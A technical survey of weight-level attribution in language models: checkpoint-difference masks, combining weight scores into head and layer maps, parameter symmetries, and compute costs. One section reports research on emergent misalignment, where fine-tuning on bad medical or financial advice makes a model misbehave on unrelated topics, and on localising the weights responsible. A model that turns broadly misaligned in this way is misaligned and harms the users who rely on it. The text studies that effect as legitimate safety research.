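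Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a trained one-layer transformer whose 2.9 million parameters expand into 331 million virtual weights. Helpful and harmful virtual weights occurred at every size. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the predictions raised the loss by only 0.01, but the helpful ones still outnumbered the model's original parameters.

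### Attributing the difference between two checkpoints

Fine-tuning can change hundreds of millions of weights slightly, and a mask can pick out the changes that matter. The replacement for each weight is then its value in the other checkpoint (a saved version of the model):

$$\theta^* = \theta_b + \alpha \odot (\theta_s - \theta_b).$$

$\theta_b$ and $\theta_s$ are the weights of the two checkpoints, and $\odot$ multiplies each difference by its own mask value. If a weight is 0.50 in one checkpoint and 0.62 in the other, a mask value of 0.25 gives 0.53.

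Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 13 classification tasks. They then copied a learned selection of fewer than 8,500 individual weights (0.01% of the total) from the fine-tuned model into the original. With the larger training sets, the resulting model's average accuracy was 91.3% on single-sentence tasks and 80.9% on tasks that compare two sentences, compared with 92.0% and 84.3% for the fully fine-tuned model. When they set the unselected weights to zero instead of their original values, the model failed even with 90% of its weights kept. The selected weights therefore account for most of the difference between the two models' performance, but the skill also depends on what the original model could already do.

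The result also depended on the optimiser. Models fine-tuned with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, had no small selection of weights that worked well unless Panigrahi and colleagues added a penalty on how far the weights moved. How local a change looks therefore depends partly on how the model was trained.

Choosing the weights that moved furthest worked much worse than learning which weights to select. Two later papers also separate the size of a change from its effect. In *Not How Many, But Which* (2026), training random parameters of Qwen2.5 models changed the weights about as much as training selected ones, but hardly changed the predictions. Most of the selected parameters were in the lower layers, although the predictions changed most in the later ones. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) compared six pairs of models before and after reasoning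 training. Shifts in the layers' gradient patterns did not track how much the weights had changed.

Reverting part of a fine-tuning update is a different test from keeping only that part, as *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) stresses for the image-and-text model CLIP. Suppose fine-tuning stores a fact in two places and either is enough for recall. The model still recalls the fact if we keep only one of the changes, and also if we revert only that one. The first result shows that the change is sufficient for recall, and the second shows that it is not necessary.

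### Learning from rewards on generated text

Arora and colleagues applied their method to the formula above, giving each row of a weight matrix one score. For an MLP neuron, these rows are its vectors of incoming and outgoing weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, a row has 4,096 weights sharing one mask value, so selecting 1% of the parameters means selecting about 20,000 rows. A row's score can't be used to tell which of its weights matter, and opposite effects within a row can cancel out. The results are also hard to compare with counts of single weights, because the 40,000 to 80,000 weights that Orgad and colleagues removed would fill only 10 to 20 rows.

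Many behaviours have no fixed right answer from which to compute a loss, but the method can learn from a reward instead. At each step the partly mixed model writes several answers to a prompt, and a judge, usually another model, rates them. The method subtracts the average rating and divides by the standard deviation, so ratings of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become 1, 1, −1 and −1. The update then changes the scores to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The judge doesn't need to be differentiable, because the gradient runs through the probabilities that the model gave to its own words. If all the answers to a prompt receive the same reward, the method learns nothing from that prompt. Any bias in the judge's ratings will also influence which rows rank high.

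In the refusal experiment described earlier, using the learned ranking damaged other abilities less than using Expected Gradients at the same budget of 1 to 2% of the parameters. The selected rows were not concentrated in the same places in the two models tested. In the 8B model, they came disproportionately from the second quarter of the layers and from the value matrices, and very rarely from the token embeddings. In the 1B model, the only visible pattern was that slightly fewer rows than expected came from the early layers.

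### When fine-tuning changes more than intended

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Arora and colleagues asked whether the intended change and the spillover depend on the same weights. Besides bad medical and financial advice, they used harmless examples that are easier to check. With one set, they trained a model to answer French prompts in German, then tested it on English prompts. With others, they trained models to talk like a pirate, use British spelling, or write entirely in capitals or lower case.

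Each model trained on 7,200 examples. The ranking was then trained on the same data to identify which rows of the update reduce the loss, with no reward involved. The top 0.1% of the update recovered nearly all of the improvement on held-out examples but less of the improvement on training examples, so the rest of the update may partly memorise particular examples. Less than 1% of the update was enough to recover the intended behaviour, while recovering the spillover usually took more. On some datasets, keeping under 0.1% preserved the intended behaviour and almost eliminated the spillover.

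The separation did not appear in every case. In Qwen 2.5 14B, bad medical advice and general misbehaviour emerged together as the selection grew, and British spelling emerged on both kinds of prompt together. Letter case was similarly entangled in Gemma 2 9B. The design also favours finding a gap, because the ranking was trained only on the intended behaviour, and nothing in that training pushed rows that cause spillover towards the top. Training a second ranking on the spillover would show how few rows are enough to cause it.

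### Swapping weights at chosen tokens

A mask on weights applies at every token, so it can't show at which tokens the changed weights matter. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) switched between the original and fine-tuned weights from one token to the next. They taught four models 1,000 invented facts about films and their actors, then prompted them with one actor's name to see whether they could supply a co-star. The models performed nearly as well as the fully fine-tuned versions when they used the fine-tuned weights only at that actor's name and at the last token before the answer. When they used the fine-tuned weights everywhere except those two places, performance was near zero.

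Activation patching would have trouble separating these two routes, because copying an activation at the last token also copies the results of earlier computation. Swapping weights changes only what the model does with the incoming information. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses the same distinction to study training. Copying a head's output from a late checkpoint into an early one tests whether that output is enough. Transplanting the head's weights tests whether what the head has learned still works on the early model's own, less developed inputs. The transplants turned a preference for the wrong answer into a preference for the right one at every early checkpoint tested.

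Nief and colleagues also traced the route at the last token to specific components. To separate the new facts from the task format, they trained another model on similar sentences that left out the facts being tested. Attention weights from that model were sufficient, but the MLPs in the final layers had to come from the model trained on the facts. The film facts therefore reached the answer through attention that had learned the task and MLPs that had learned the actors.

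## Combining scores into maps of heads and layers

A component map depends on which weights count as part of each head, matrix or layer, and on the rule for combining their scores. Two reasonable combining rules can rank the same heads in opposite orders.

### Cutting the matrices into heads

In a layer with $d = 512$ and eight heads, each head works with vectors of length 64. If we write a matrix product as $y = Wx$, a head's query, key and value matrices are each $64 \times 512$, and its output matrix is $512 \times 64$. Software usually combines the heads' matrices into large ones. Head 3's weights are then in rows 129 to 192 of the large query, key and value matrices, but in columns 129 to 192 of the large output matrix. Slicing the output matrix by rows is an easy mistake to make, because the matrix is square and the code runs without an error, but each slice then mixes weights from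 all eight heads.

Differing storage conventions add to the confusion. Hugging Face's code for GPT-2 stores each matrix with its rows and columns swapped, and fuses the query, key and value matrices into one block with all the queries first. Its code for Pythia, another family of open models, orders the fused block by head instead. A quick check is to zero the slice that should hold one head's value weights, along with any value bias for that head. That head's output should then be zero, and the outputs of the other heads in the layer should not change.

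Llama 3.1 8B uses grouped-query attention. Each layer has 32 query heads but only eight key matrices and eight value matrices, so four query heads share each matrix. The simplest accurate map gives each shared matrix its own cell, since zeroing a shared weight affects all four heads. Adding the shared score to each head's total would count it four times.

Signed scores also let a researcher split a shared matrix's score exactly among the four heads that use it. The researcher gives each head its own copy of the matrix and computes a gradient for each copy. The gradient for a shared weight is the sum of the gradients for its four copies, so the copies' signed scores add up to the shared weight's score. Absolute scores may not add up this way. If the copies of a weight have signed scores of 3, −3, 0 and 0, their absolute scores sum to 6, but the shared weight scores 0.

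### Neurons, normalisation and embeddings

Each MLP in a Llama-style model has three matrices. The gate and up matrices both expand the stream vector. The model applies a nonlinear function to the gate matrix's output, multiplies the result entry by entry with the up matrix's output, and uses the down matrix to bring the product back to length $d$. Each neuron therefore has a row in the gate matrix, a row in the up matrix and a column in the down matrix. The pruning method *NIRVANA* (2025) scores a neuron by summing $|wg|$ over the weights in all three.

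A head or neuron has weights in several matrices, and pruning has to remove them together. *LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) removed about 20% of LLaMA-7B's parameters as whole heads and neurons, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 12.62 to 19.09. Pruning each matrix by its own scores instead, so that one matrix could lose neuron 5 while the next lost neuron 9, raised perplexity to 68,378.

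Normalisation gains don't need their own cells. A signed score measures how the loss responds when a weight changes by a small percentage, and doubling a gain has the same effect as doubling every weight applied to the entry it scales. The gain's signed score therefore equals the sum of those weights' signed scores, so including both would count the same quantity twice. Folding the gains into the matrices removes the duplicate without changing the matrix weights' signed scores.

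Embedding scores are harder to interpret. Each token has its own row in the embedding table, so the scores largely reflect which words the examples contain. Many small models also use the same table to turn the final stream vector into logits, so its gradient combines the effects of both uses. Stoehr and colleagues left out embeddings and bias terms. That is reasonable for a map of heads and layers, but readers need to know about the omission because the token embeddings of GPT-Neo 125M hold about 39 million weights, nearly a third of the model.

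### Rules for combining the scores

Suppose two heads have four weights each, with these signed scores:

$$A = (0.9,\ 0.05,\ -0.05,\ 0), \qquad B = (0.5,\ 0.4,\ -0.5,\ -0.4).$$

| Rule | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum absolute score | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Sum of absolute scores | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Mean absolute score | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Signed sum | 0.9 | 0 |
| Weights in the top three by absolute score | 1 | 2 |
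| That count divided by the head's size | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Head A ranks higher by the maximum and the signed sum, and head B ranks higher by all the other rules. The maximum depends on a single weight's score, so it can find a head with one very influential weight, but it is also the rule most easily distorted by a score that is high by chance. The sum of absolute scores treats each weight as if it alone were removed. The signed sum estimates the effect of removing all the weights together, and this estimate is zero for head B because its weights' scores cancel exactly.

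The sign of the sum also shows whether a head promotes the behaviour or works against it. Head A's sum is positive, so the head works against the behaviour. A map coloured by absolute value would hide this.

Pruning studies mostly add up scores. *Before Parc Fermé* (2026), which prunes language models for self-driving cars, sums first-order scores over each group of weights that must be removed together. Ma and colleagues compared four ways of combining the scores of a group's matrices on LLaMA-7B. After pruning, perplexity was 66.13 with the sum, 62.59 with the maximum, 77.63 with the product and 130.00 with only the last matrix in the group. But using only the last matrix gave the best accuracy on all three multiple-choice tests in that comparison. They chose the sum as a compromise.

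They also compared adding absolute scores with adding signed scores inside each matrix and then taking the absolute value of the total. On LLaMA-7B with 20% of the parameters removed, absolute scores did better, with an average accuracy of 56.7% against 53.3%. On ChatGLM-6B with 10% removed, absolute scores gave 36.5%, against 46.2% for signed sums and 45.2% for removing groups at random. Some of this may be noise, because the scores came from just ten short text samples. As with single weights, pruning results are weaker evidence about the top of a ranking than about the bottom.

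### The effect of size

In GPT-Neo 125M, each head matrix has 49,152 weights and each MLP matrix has 2,359,296, as many as the layer's 48 head matrices combined. If all the scores were random noise from the same distribution, summing their absolute values would make each MLP matrix about 48 times as bright as a head matrix on the map.

The maximum also tends to be higher for large matrices, because they have more scores and so more chances of an extreme value. With normally distributed noise, the largest score would typically be about 4.3 standard deviations from zero in a head matrix and 5.1 in an MLP matrix. The gap grows with heavier tails. If the share of scores above $x$ falls as $1/x^3$, the MLP maximum would be about 3.6 times the head maximum. Stoehr and colleagues' memorisation map uses the maximum, but this bias can't explain why one value matrix stood out in it, because that matrix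 is one of the small ones.

Dividing a component's total score by its number of weights removes the advantage of large matrices but can hide a small group of important weights. For example, an MLP matrix with 1,000 crucial weights and two million irrelevant ones has a low mean. This is a flaw if the map is meant to show each component's total importance, which the sum measures, but not if it is meant to show average importance per weight.

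Counts of selected weights need the same correction. If a researcher selects the top 0.1% of weights, about 49 would fall in each head matrix and 2,359 in each MLP matrix by chance alone. Dividing the actual count by the expected count gives the enrichment, where 1 means no more than chance. This ratio is unreliable for very small selections. At 0.001%, a head matrix would contain 0.49 selected weights on average. A matrix with three would look six times enriched, but about eight of the model's 576 head matrices would have three or more by chance alone.

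A count map also does not show which weights were selected. As a control, Orgad and colleagues removed random weights that matched their selected set in the number of weights per matrix and in the size of the weights. The two sets had identical count maps, but removing the random set did not reproduce the fall in harmful answers.

### Thresholds within a layer and across the model

Counting selected weights requires a threshold, and the shape of the map can depend on whether that threshold applies across all layers or within each one. Suppose layer 1 has scores of 9, 8, 6 and 3, and layer 2 has scores of 7, 2, 1 and 0.5. The top half of all eight weights includes three from layer 1 and one from layer 2. Taking the top half within each layer gives two from each, so the map is flat, as in MathNeuro.

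Ranking weights within each row, as Wei and colleagues do, also hides differences between heads. A head's query, key and value slices consist of whole rows, so every head has the same number of top-ranked weights in those slices. The counts can differ between heads only in the output matrix, where each row spans all the heads.

Normalising scores by layer has a similar effect without any threshold. Michel and colleagues divided each head's score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer. If one layer has heads scoring 3 and 4 and another has heads scoring 0.03 and 0.04, both end up with 0.6 and 0.8. The normalised scores still show which heads matter most within a layer, but they can't show which layer matters more.

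A global threshold preserves differences between layers if the scores are comparable. Weight-times-gradient scores are comparable in that they all estimate a change in the same loss, but they still favour small layers in some networks. Tanaka, Kunin and colleagues proved in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) that in simple layered networks each layer's signed scores add up to the same total, so the average score per weight is inversely proportional to the layer's size.

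*Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), on pruning small intrusion-detection networks, describes problems with both global and per-layer thresholds. Removing the smallest weights across the whole network can eliminate entire layers at very high sparsity, while removing an equal fraction from every layer tends to ruin the smallest layer first.

Maps usually work better with a global threshold and with enrichment instead of raw counts. The layer profile also needs a direct check. Ma and colleagues pruned heads and neurons from one layer at a time and found that the first and last layers were by far the most sensitive, which a within-layer threshold could not have revealed.

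### What the signed sum measures

The signed sum is the only rule in the table that corresponds exactly to something in the model's activations. Take a matrix that computes $y = Wx$ for a single token. Weight $W_{ij}$ affects the loss only by multiplying $x_j$ and adding the result to $y_i$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\, x_j.$$

Multiplying by the weight and adding up the row gives

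$$\sum_j W_{ij}\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\sum_j W_{ij}x_j = y_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}.$$

The weights' signed scores add up to the output's activation times its gradient. For a row of weights $(2, -1)$ and an input of $(3, 4)$, the output is 2. If the output's gradient is −0.5, the two weights score −3 and 2, which add up to −1, or $2 \times -0.5$. The absolute scores add up to 5, mostly because the two weights cancel each other's contributions to the output.

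For a longer text, the right-hand side becomes a sum over tokens. If the matrix has a bias, the identity holds when the sum also includes the bias's signed score.

For an attention head, let $z_t$ be the mixture of values that the head collects at token $t$, and let $h_t = W_O z_t$ be the vector that it adds to the residual stream. Adding up the whole output slice gives

$$\sum_{i,j} (W_O)_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial (W_O)_{ij}} = \sum_t h_t \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}.$$

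Michel and colleagues derived the same quantity in 2019 by multiplying each head's output by a gate $\xi$, normally equal to 1, and taking the derivative of the loss with respect to the gate. By the chain rule, that derivative equals the right-hand side above. They then took the absolute value for each example, averaged over examples and normalised by layer. For a single example, the signed sum therefore matches their score up to sign and normalisation. Weight scores averaged over many examples aren't enough to recover their score, because positive and negative examples cancel out in the average.

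A signed map of heads can therefore be computed from activations and their gradients alone. Weight scores add information only about how a head's total divides among its weights. The map is also a first-order estimate, which may be inaccurate for a change as large as removing a whole head.

### Equal totals inside a head

Doubling a head's value matrix has the same effect on the model as doubling its output matrix. Since the signed sum over a matrix measures how the loss responds to scaling that matrix, the two sums must be equal. The query and key sums are equal for the same reason, because doubling either matrix doubles the numbers from which the head computes its attention pattern. In a Llama-style MLP, the sum over a neuron's up row equals the sum over its down column. Tanaka and colleagues proved that, for neurons with ReLU-type activations, the sum over a neuron's incoming weights equals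 the sum over its outgoing ones. All of these equalities require any bias to be included with its matrix, and with grouped-query attention, the equalities for heads hold over each group as a whole.

A head's value and output matrices have the same total score, so a map with separate signed cells for them shows every number twice. Adding up all four of the head's matrices is worse, because it gives twice the value–output total plus twice the query–key total. The value–output total alone estimates the effect of removing the head. The query–key total estimates the effect of setting the head's queries to zero, which would make it attend equally to all the tokens available to it.

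These equalities also affect averages. In Llama 3.1 8B, a layer's shared value matrices have a quarter as many weights as its output matrix but the same signed total, so their average signed score is four times as large. A map of averages would make the value matrices look more important purely because of the architecture.

When signed head scores are added up within a layer, the scores of heads that push in opposite directions cancel out. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) found this problem with activation-based scores in a classifier that detects prompt injection, meaning text written to hijack a language model. Some heads pushed towards the label "injection" and others towards "benign", so a total near zero could come from strong opposing heads. They therefore tracked the positive and negative totals separately, which can also be done for a layer map made from weight scores.

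### Rewriting a head without changing it

A trained model is only one of many sets of weights that compute the same function. For one head, choose any invertible square matrix $A$ whose side equals the length of the head's value vectors, and make the replacements

$$W_V \to A\,W_V, \qquad W_O \to W_O A^{-1}.$$

The head now mixes the values $A W_V x$ with the same attention pattern as before. $A^{-1}$ then undoes the change, so the output is identical for every input.

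The gradients change in the opposite way to the weights. If $G_V$ and $G_O$ are the gradients for the two matrices, the new ones are $A^{-\top}G_V$ and $G_O A^{\top}$. The signed sum over a matrix is the trace of the transposed weights times the gradients, so for the value matrix

$$\mathrm{tr}\big((A W_V)^\top A^{-\top} G_V\big) = \mathrm{tr}\big(W_V^\top A^\top A^{-\top} G_V\big) = \mathrm{tr}\big(W_V^\top G_V\big).$$

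The same cancellation works for the output matrix. The signed sum stays the same, but the individual scores generally don't.

A tiny head illustrates this. It has a single input $x = 1$, two value entries and one output, and the gradient for the output is −1. Its value weights are $(2, 0)$ and its output weights are $(0.5, -1)$, so the output is $0.5 \times 2 - 1 \times 0 = 1$. If $A$ adds the first value entry to the second, the value weights become $(2, 2)$ and the output weights become $(1.5, -1)$, but the output is still $1.5 \times 2 - 1 \times 2 = 1$.

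| Output matrix | Original head | Rewritten head |
|---|---|---|
| Signed scores | −1, 0 | −3, 2 |
| Signed sum | −1 | −1 |
| Maximum absolute score | 1 | 3 |
| Sum of absolute scores | 1 | 5 |
| Weights with absolute score above 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

One weight appears to produce the head's entire effect in the original version, but two weights appear to counteract each other in the rewritten version, even though both versions describe the same head.

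*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, lists this freedom for every head in a standard transformer, along with a similar one for the query and key matrices. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that only the product of the value and output matrices can be identified from what the attention part computes. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) therefore describes each head by its two products, query–key and value–output. It also notes that one head can be split into two that share its attention pattern and divide its output in any proportion. The signed sum would split in the same proportion, so even a signed map depends on how the model divides its computation among heads.

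Llama and many other models mark a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors, and most ways of mixing query entries would interfere with this rotation. Mixing value entries is still possible, but heads that share a value matrix must all use the same $A$.

### How much this matters in practice

In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) tested the simplest rewriting, which multiplies one matrix of a pair by a constant and divides the other by the same constant. In 66 tests on the attention layers of text classifiers, Kim applied different constants to different heads and ranked the heads by gradient size before and after. No predicted label changed, but in the median test only one of the top three heads stayed in the top three.

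The choice of heads affected accuracy when Kim pruned the models. In the most extreme case, a sentiment classifier, the two versions each led to the removal of 22 heads, four of which differed. One pruned model had an accuracy of 50.9%, close to guessing, and the other had 94.8%. Kim also proved that suitable constants can produce any ranking of the heads, as long as the heads' gradients are not zero.

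Kim chose the constants, so these results show what can happen, not how distorted an ordinary checkpoint is. In the eight public models Kim examined, the constants needed to balance the paired matrices were fairly mild, between 0.84 and 1.08. But even the mildest rescaling in the tests changed some rankings, and common tools for compressing models rescale or rotate weights without changing the function, so a map made after that step could differ from one made before it.

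Multiplying the gradient by the weight solves the rescaling problem, as it does for normalisation gains, but not the mixing problem in the table. Mixing can also affect MLP weights. Some compression methods rotate the entire residual stream, which mixes the weights within each neuron's rows and columns and changes their individual scores, but not the signed sum of the scores over each row or column.

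Single-weight scores, maxima and counts therefore describe a particular stored checkpoint. Zeroing the selected weights is still a valid experiment on that checkpoint, but an equivalent copy could yield a different and perhaps longer list, so a claim that "the behaviour depends on 50,000 weights" applies only to the checkpoint tested.

Kim derives a score that can't cancel and doesn't depend on $A$. It is the size of the gradient with respect to the product of the paired matrices, restricted to changes that the pair can make. Computing it requires only the ordinary gradients and some small matrix inversions, but it measures sensitivity to small changes rather than the effect of removal. Kim also warns that a consistent ranking isn't necessarily a good one. After balancing, equivalent models lost exactly the same heads, but losing them could still hurt accuracy.

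### What a published map should report

Readers can interpret a component map only if they know how the researcher made it. Besides the examples and the loss, the description should include:

- the exact checkpoint, and whether any tool had folded, rescaled, rotated or compressed its weights
- the score for a single weight, its sign convention, and whether absolute values came before or after averaging over examples
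- how the researcher cut fused and shared matrices, and which weights the map leaves out
- the combining rule, the number of weights in each cell, and any normalisation by size or layer
- for counts, the fraction selected and whether the ranking covered a row, a matrix, a layer or the whole model
- how much the cells vary between separate samples of examples

The signed sum over each head's output slice is a good default for a map of heads, with the query–key sum in a separate panel. If the argument is about individual weights, a map of enrichment can accompany it. The researcher can then rewrite every head with a random $A$, check that the model's predictions have not changed, and draw the maps again. Any bright spot that moves or disappears came from how the checkpoint stored its weights.

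## What the computation costs in large models

Scoring every weight of an eight-billion-parameter model with gradients takes less than a minute on one modern GPU. Measuring the same effects by zeroing the weights one at a time would take far more computation than training the model did. Memory is often the tighter limit, because a full list of scores takes more space than the model.

### Counting operations

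Take a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B and 412 examples, the number that Orgad and colleagues used. At 512 tokens each, the examples come to about 211,000 tokens. In a forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because it computes gradients for both the activations and the weights. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) calls this 1:2 ratio standard. One gradient pass over all the examples therefore takes

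$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 211{,}000 \approx 1.0 \times 10^{16} \text{ operations}.$$

Nvidia's H100 GPU can in theory perform $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, but real workloads reach only part of that. *MLSYSIM* (2026) cites 38 to 43% of the peak for Meta's training of Llama 3, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) measured 56% in a smaller training run. If the GPU performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, the gradient pass takes 25 seconds, and a comparison set of the same size takes another 25 seconds.

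The formula leaves out the operations that compare tokens with each other inside attention. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) adds $12 \times \text{layers} \times d \times \text{text length}$ operations per token for these comparisons. With 32 layers and $d = 4{,}096$, this raises the estimate by 1.7% for texts of 512 tokens and by 27% for texts of 8,192. The formula also counts the input embedding table, although the model only looks up rows of the table and doesn't multiply by all of it. Leaving the table out would lower the estimate by 6 or 7%.

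Each ablation needs its own forward pass, which takes $3.4 \times 10^{15}$ operations, or 8.4 seconds.

| Unit to zero | Number in the model | Operations | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 1,024 | $3.5 \times 10^{18}$ | 2.4 hours |
| MLP neuron | 458,752 | $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ | 45 days |
| Weight | 8 billion | $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ | 2,100 years |

Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Profiling and optimization of multi-card GPU machine learning jobs* (2025). By the same formula, training the 8B model took about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so ablating every weight would take about 37 times as many. Storing the intact model's activations could cut the times for heads and neurons by about half, since zeroing a head in layer 20 changes nothing in layers 1 to 19.

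Testing combinations of units is practical only when the units are very large, such as whole layers. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) reports testing 8,000 random combinations of removed layers in LLaMA-2-7B in about 15 minutes on an older V100 GPU. Even at the V100's peak speed, 15 minutes allows only about a thousand tokens per combination, so the individual measurements must be noisy. Testing all $2^{32}$ combinations of the model's 32 layers at that rate would take 15 years.

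### What has to fit in memory

| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (16-bit) | 16 GB | 140 GB |
| Gradients (16-bit) | 16 GB | 140 GB |
| Running totals of scores (32-bit) | 32 GB | 280 GB |
| Total before activations | 64 GB | 560 GB |

The smaller model fits on one 80 GB GPU with some room for activations. The larger one would fill seven such GPUs, so it needs at least eight. Its gradient pass still takes less than four minutes of total GPU time.

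Storing the totals in 16 bits would save memory but could make them inaccurate. The common bfloat16 format keeps only eight significant binary digits, so a total that grows by 1 at each step stops growing at 256, because the format can't represent 257. A sum of 412 absolute scores of similar size would stop growing in the same way.

A researcher making a component map can avoid storing most of these numbers. *Full Parameter Fine-tuning for Large Language Models with Limited Resources* (2023) describes a training method that uses each matrix's gradient as soon as the backward pass produces it, then discards it. For attribution, a similar hook can multiply the gradient by the weights, add the products to each head's total and free the memory. The largest gradient in Llama 3.1 8B, for the output projection, takes about 1 GB, so memory use falls from 64 GB to about 17 GB plus activations.

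This works for signed sums and for absolute scores computed separately on each example, since both can be added up as they arrive. It doesn't work if the absolute value is taken after averaging, because the average of each weight's scores isn't known until the last example. In that case, the researcher can score a few matrices at a time and repeat the pass for the next few. *ChunkFT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes gradients for only a chosen part of the model at any moment. It uses this to fine-tune Llama 3 8B on one 24 GB GPU and the 70B version on two 80 GB GPUs.

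Activations can also take a lot of memory, because the backward pass needs values from every layer. Software can keep only each layer's input and recompute the rest when the backward pass reaches that layer. The extra forward pass raises the operation count by a third, which increases the time in the example from 25 seconds to 34. Sharding divides the weights, gradients and totals among several GPUs, so eight GPUs would each hold 70 GB of the larger model's 560 GB. *Trained Miniatures* (2025) reports using both techniques to fine-tune small models for marketing.

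### Finding the top weights without a full sort

One way to rank weights across the whole model is to sort all eight billion scores. *SwiftPrune* (2025) points out that as models grow, sorting comes to take longer than computing the scores, and uses summary statistics such as the mean and variance instead. This is risky for attribution, which needs a threshold far out in the tail. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the top 0.001% would start 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, but with heavier tails many more weights would pass that threshold. Estimating the threshold from a random sample is also unreliable, because a sample of a million weights would contain only about ten from the top 0.001%.

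The exact set of top-scoring weights is easy to find when the selection is very small. The top 0.001% of eight billion weights is 80,000 weights, and each of them must be among the top 80,000 in its own matrix. Llama 3.1 8B has 224 matrices in its layers, so the researcher can take the top 80,000 from each and sort the resulting 18 million candidates. For a larger selection, such as the top 5%, a histogram is enough. The researcher counts how many scores fall into each of several thousand narrow ranges, which takes one pass, then adds up the counts from the top to find the threshold.

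### Why absolute scores need separate gradients

A signed average needs only the gradient of the average loss, so the GPU can process many examples together. An average of absolute scores needs a separate gradient for each example, because positive and negative scores would otherwise cancel within the batch.

Fisher scores have the same requirement, because they average squared gradients. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) note in *Fishers for Free?* that most software can't compute this average efficiently, so people often process one example at a time and lose the speed of large batches. The number of operations stays about the same, but the GPU must also update eight billion totals after each example. Each update moves 96 GB of data, because the GPU reads the weights, gradients and totals and writes the new totals. At an H100's 3.35 terabytes a second, 412 updates add about 12 seconds to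 the original 25.

Li, Dangel and colleagues avoid the extra passes by reusing the running average of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser keeps during training. Adam squares the average gradient of each batch, whereas the usual Fisher score averages the squared gradients of individual examples, but Adam's version performed about as well in six settings. For attribution it could at most replace the comparison set, since it reflects the training data and not a chosen behaviour, and few public models are released with it.

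Absolute scores for heads are easier to compute because they require only each head's output and the gradient with respect to that output, both of which stay separate for each example in an ordinary batch.

### Forward passes, gradients and published timings

A forward-only score such as Wanda takes a third of the operations of a gradient score, or about 8 seconds in the example. It can also score one matrix at a time, so it needs little memory beyond the weights. Christ and colleagues justify using a forward-only score partly on the grounds that gradient methods are computationally infeasible for large models. The arithmetic doesn't support that claim for the models they studied, which had at most eight billion parameters.

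Published timings vary much more than the operation counts. *Wanda++* (Yang, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) timed several pruning methods on H100s, using 128 samples of 2,048 tokens.

| Method | Information used | 7B model | 65B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | Activations only | 55 s | 628 s |
| Block-level gradients | Gradient of each layer's own output size | 147 s | 1,461 s |
| SparseGPT | Second derivatives of each matrix's output error | 322 s | not reported |
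| GBLM | Activations and full-model gradients | 5,801 s | 49,663 s |

A full gradient pass over this much text should take the 7B model about 28 seconds by the formula, but GBLM took roughly 200 times longer. It used 26 GB of GPU memory, which is about enough for the weights and one set of gradients, so its running totals may have been in main memory. Copying data between main memory and the GPU could explain much of the delay. Wanda also took about six times longer than its estimated 9 seconds, so the estimates are better treated as lower limits.

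*Accurate Sublayer Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports very different times for Llama-2 7B, with 73 seconds for the gradient-based LLM-Pruner and 65 for Wanda. But LLM-Pruner may have been run on much less text in that comparison, since its developers used only ten short samples in their own experiments. The gap between the two gradient timings still shows that running time depends heavily on the implementation and the amount of data.

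The block-level method is fast because each backward pass covers only one layer. But the loss it differentiates is the size of that layer's output, so, like Wanda, it does not measure a weight's effect on the behaviour under study.

Low-rank adapters, pairs of small matrices whose product represents a change to a large one, are another way to reduce the computation. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) reports that using them to estimate importance halved GPU memory and cut operations by over 96%, with pruning results comparable to those from full gradients. The forward pass alone takes a third of the operations needed to compute gradients, so the 96% reduction can't apply to the whole computation on the same text.

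### Paths, curvature and learned masks

Path-integrated gradients repeat the gradient pass at several points along a path. Arora and colleagues used between 5 and 30 points per example when attributing behaviour to activations. In the example, attributing behaviour to weights would take about four minutes with 10 points and 13 minutes with 30. Expected Gradients uses one random point per example, so it takes as much computation as an ordinary gradient score, but its estimates are noisier.

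The computation needed for second-order scores depends on how many interactions between weights they include. A full matrix of second derivatives for eight billion weights would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries and take up more than 100 exabytes, even if each pair were stored only once. SparseGPT avoids this by treating each weight matrix separately. The method in *The LLM Surgeon* (2023) makes weaker assumptions about how weights interact, but it took 2 days and 8 hours on four H100s to prune individual weights in Llama-2 7B, while SparseGPT took less than 5 minutes on one GPU.

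Memory limits how fine-grained a learned mask can be. A mask on every weight of an 8B model would need 32 GB for the scores and another 64 GB for the two running averages that Adam keeps for each score. Arora and colleagues gave each row of 4,096 weights a single score, which reduces the total to about 24 MB. They also needed 48 GB to hold two checkpoints and a mixture of them, plus 16 GB for gradients if the software keeps them all at once.

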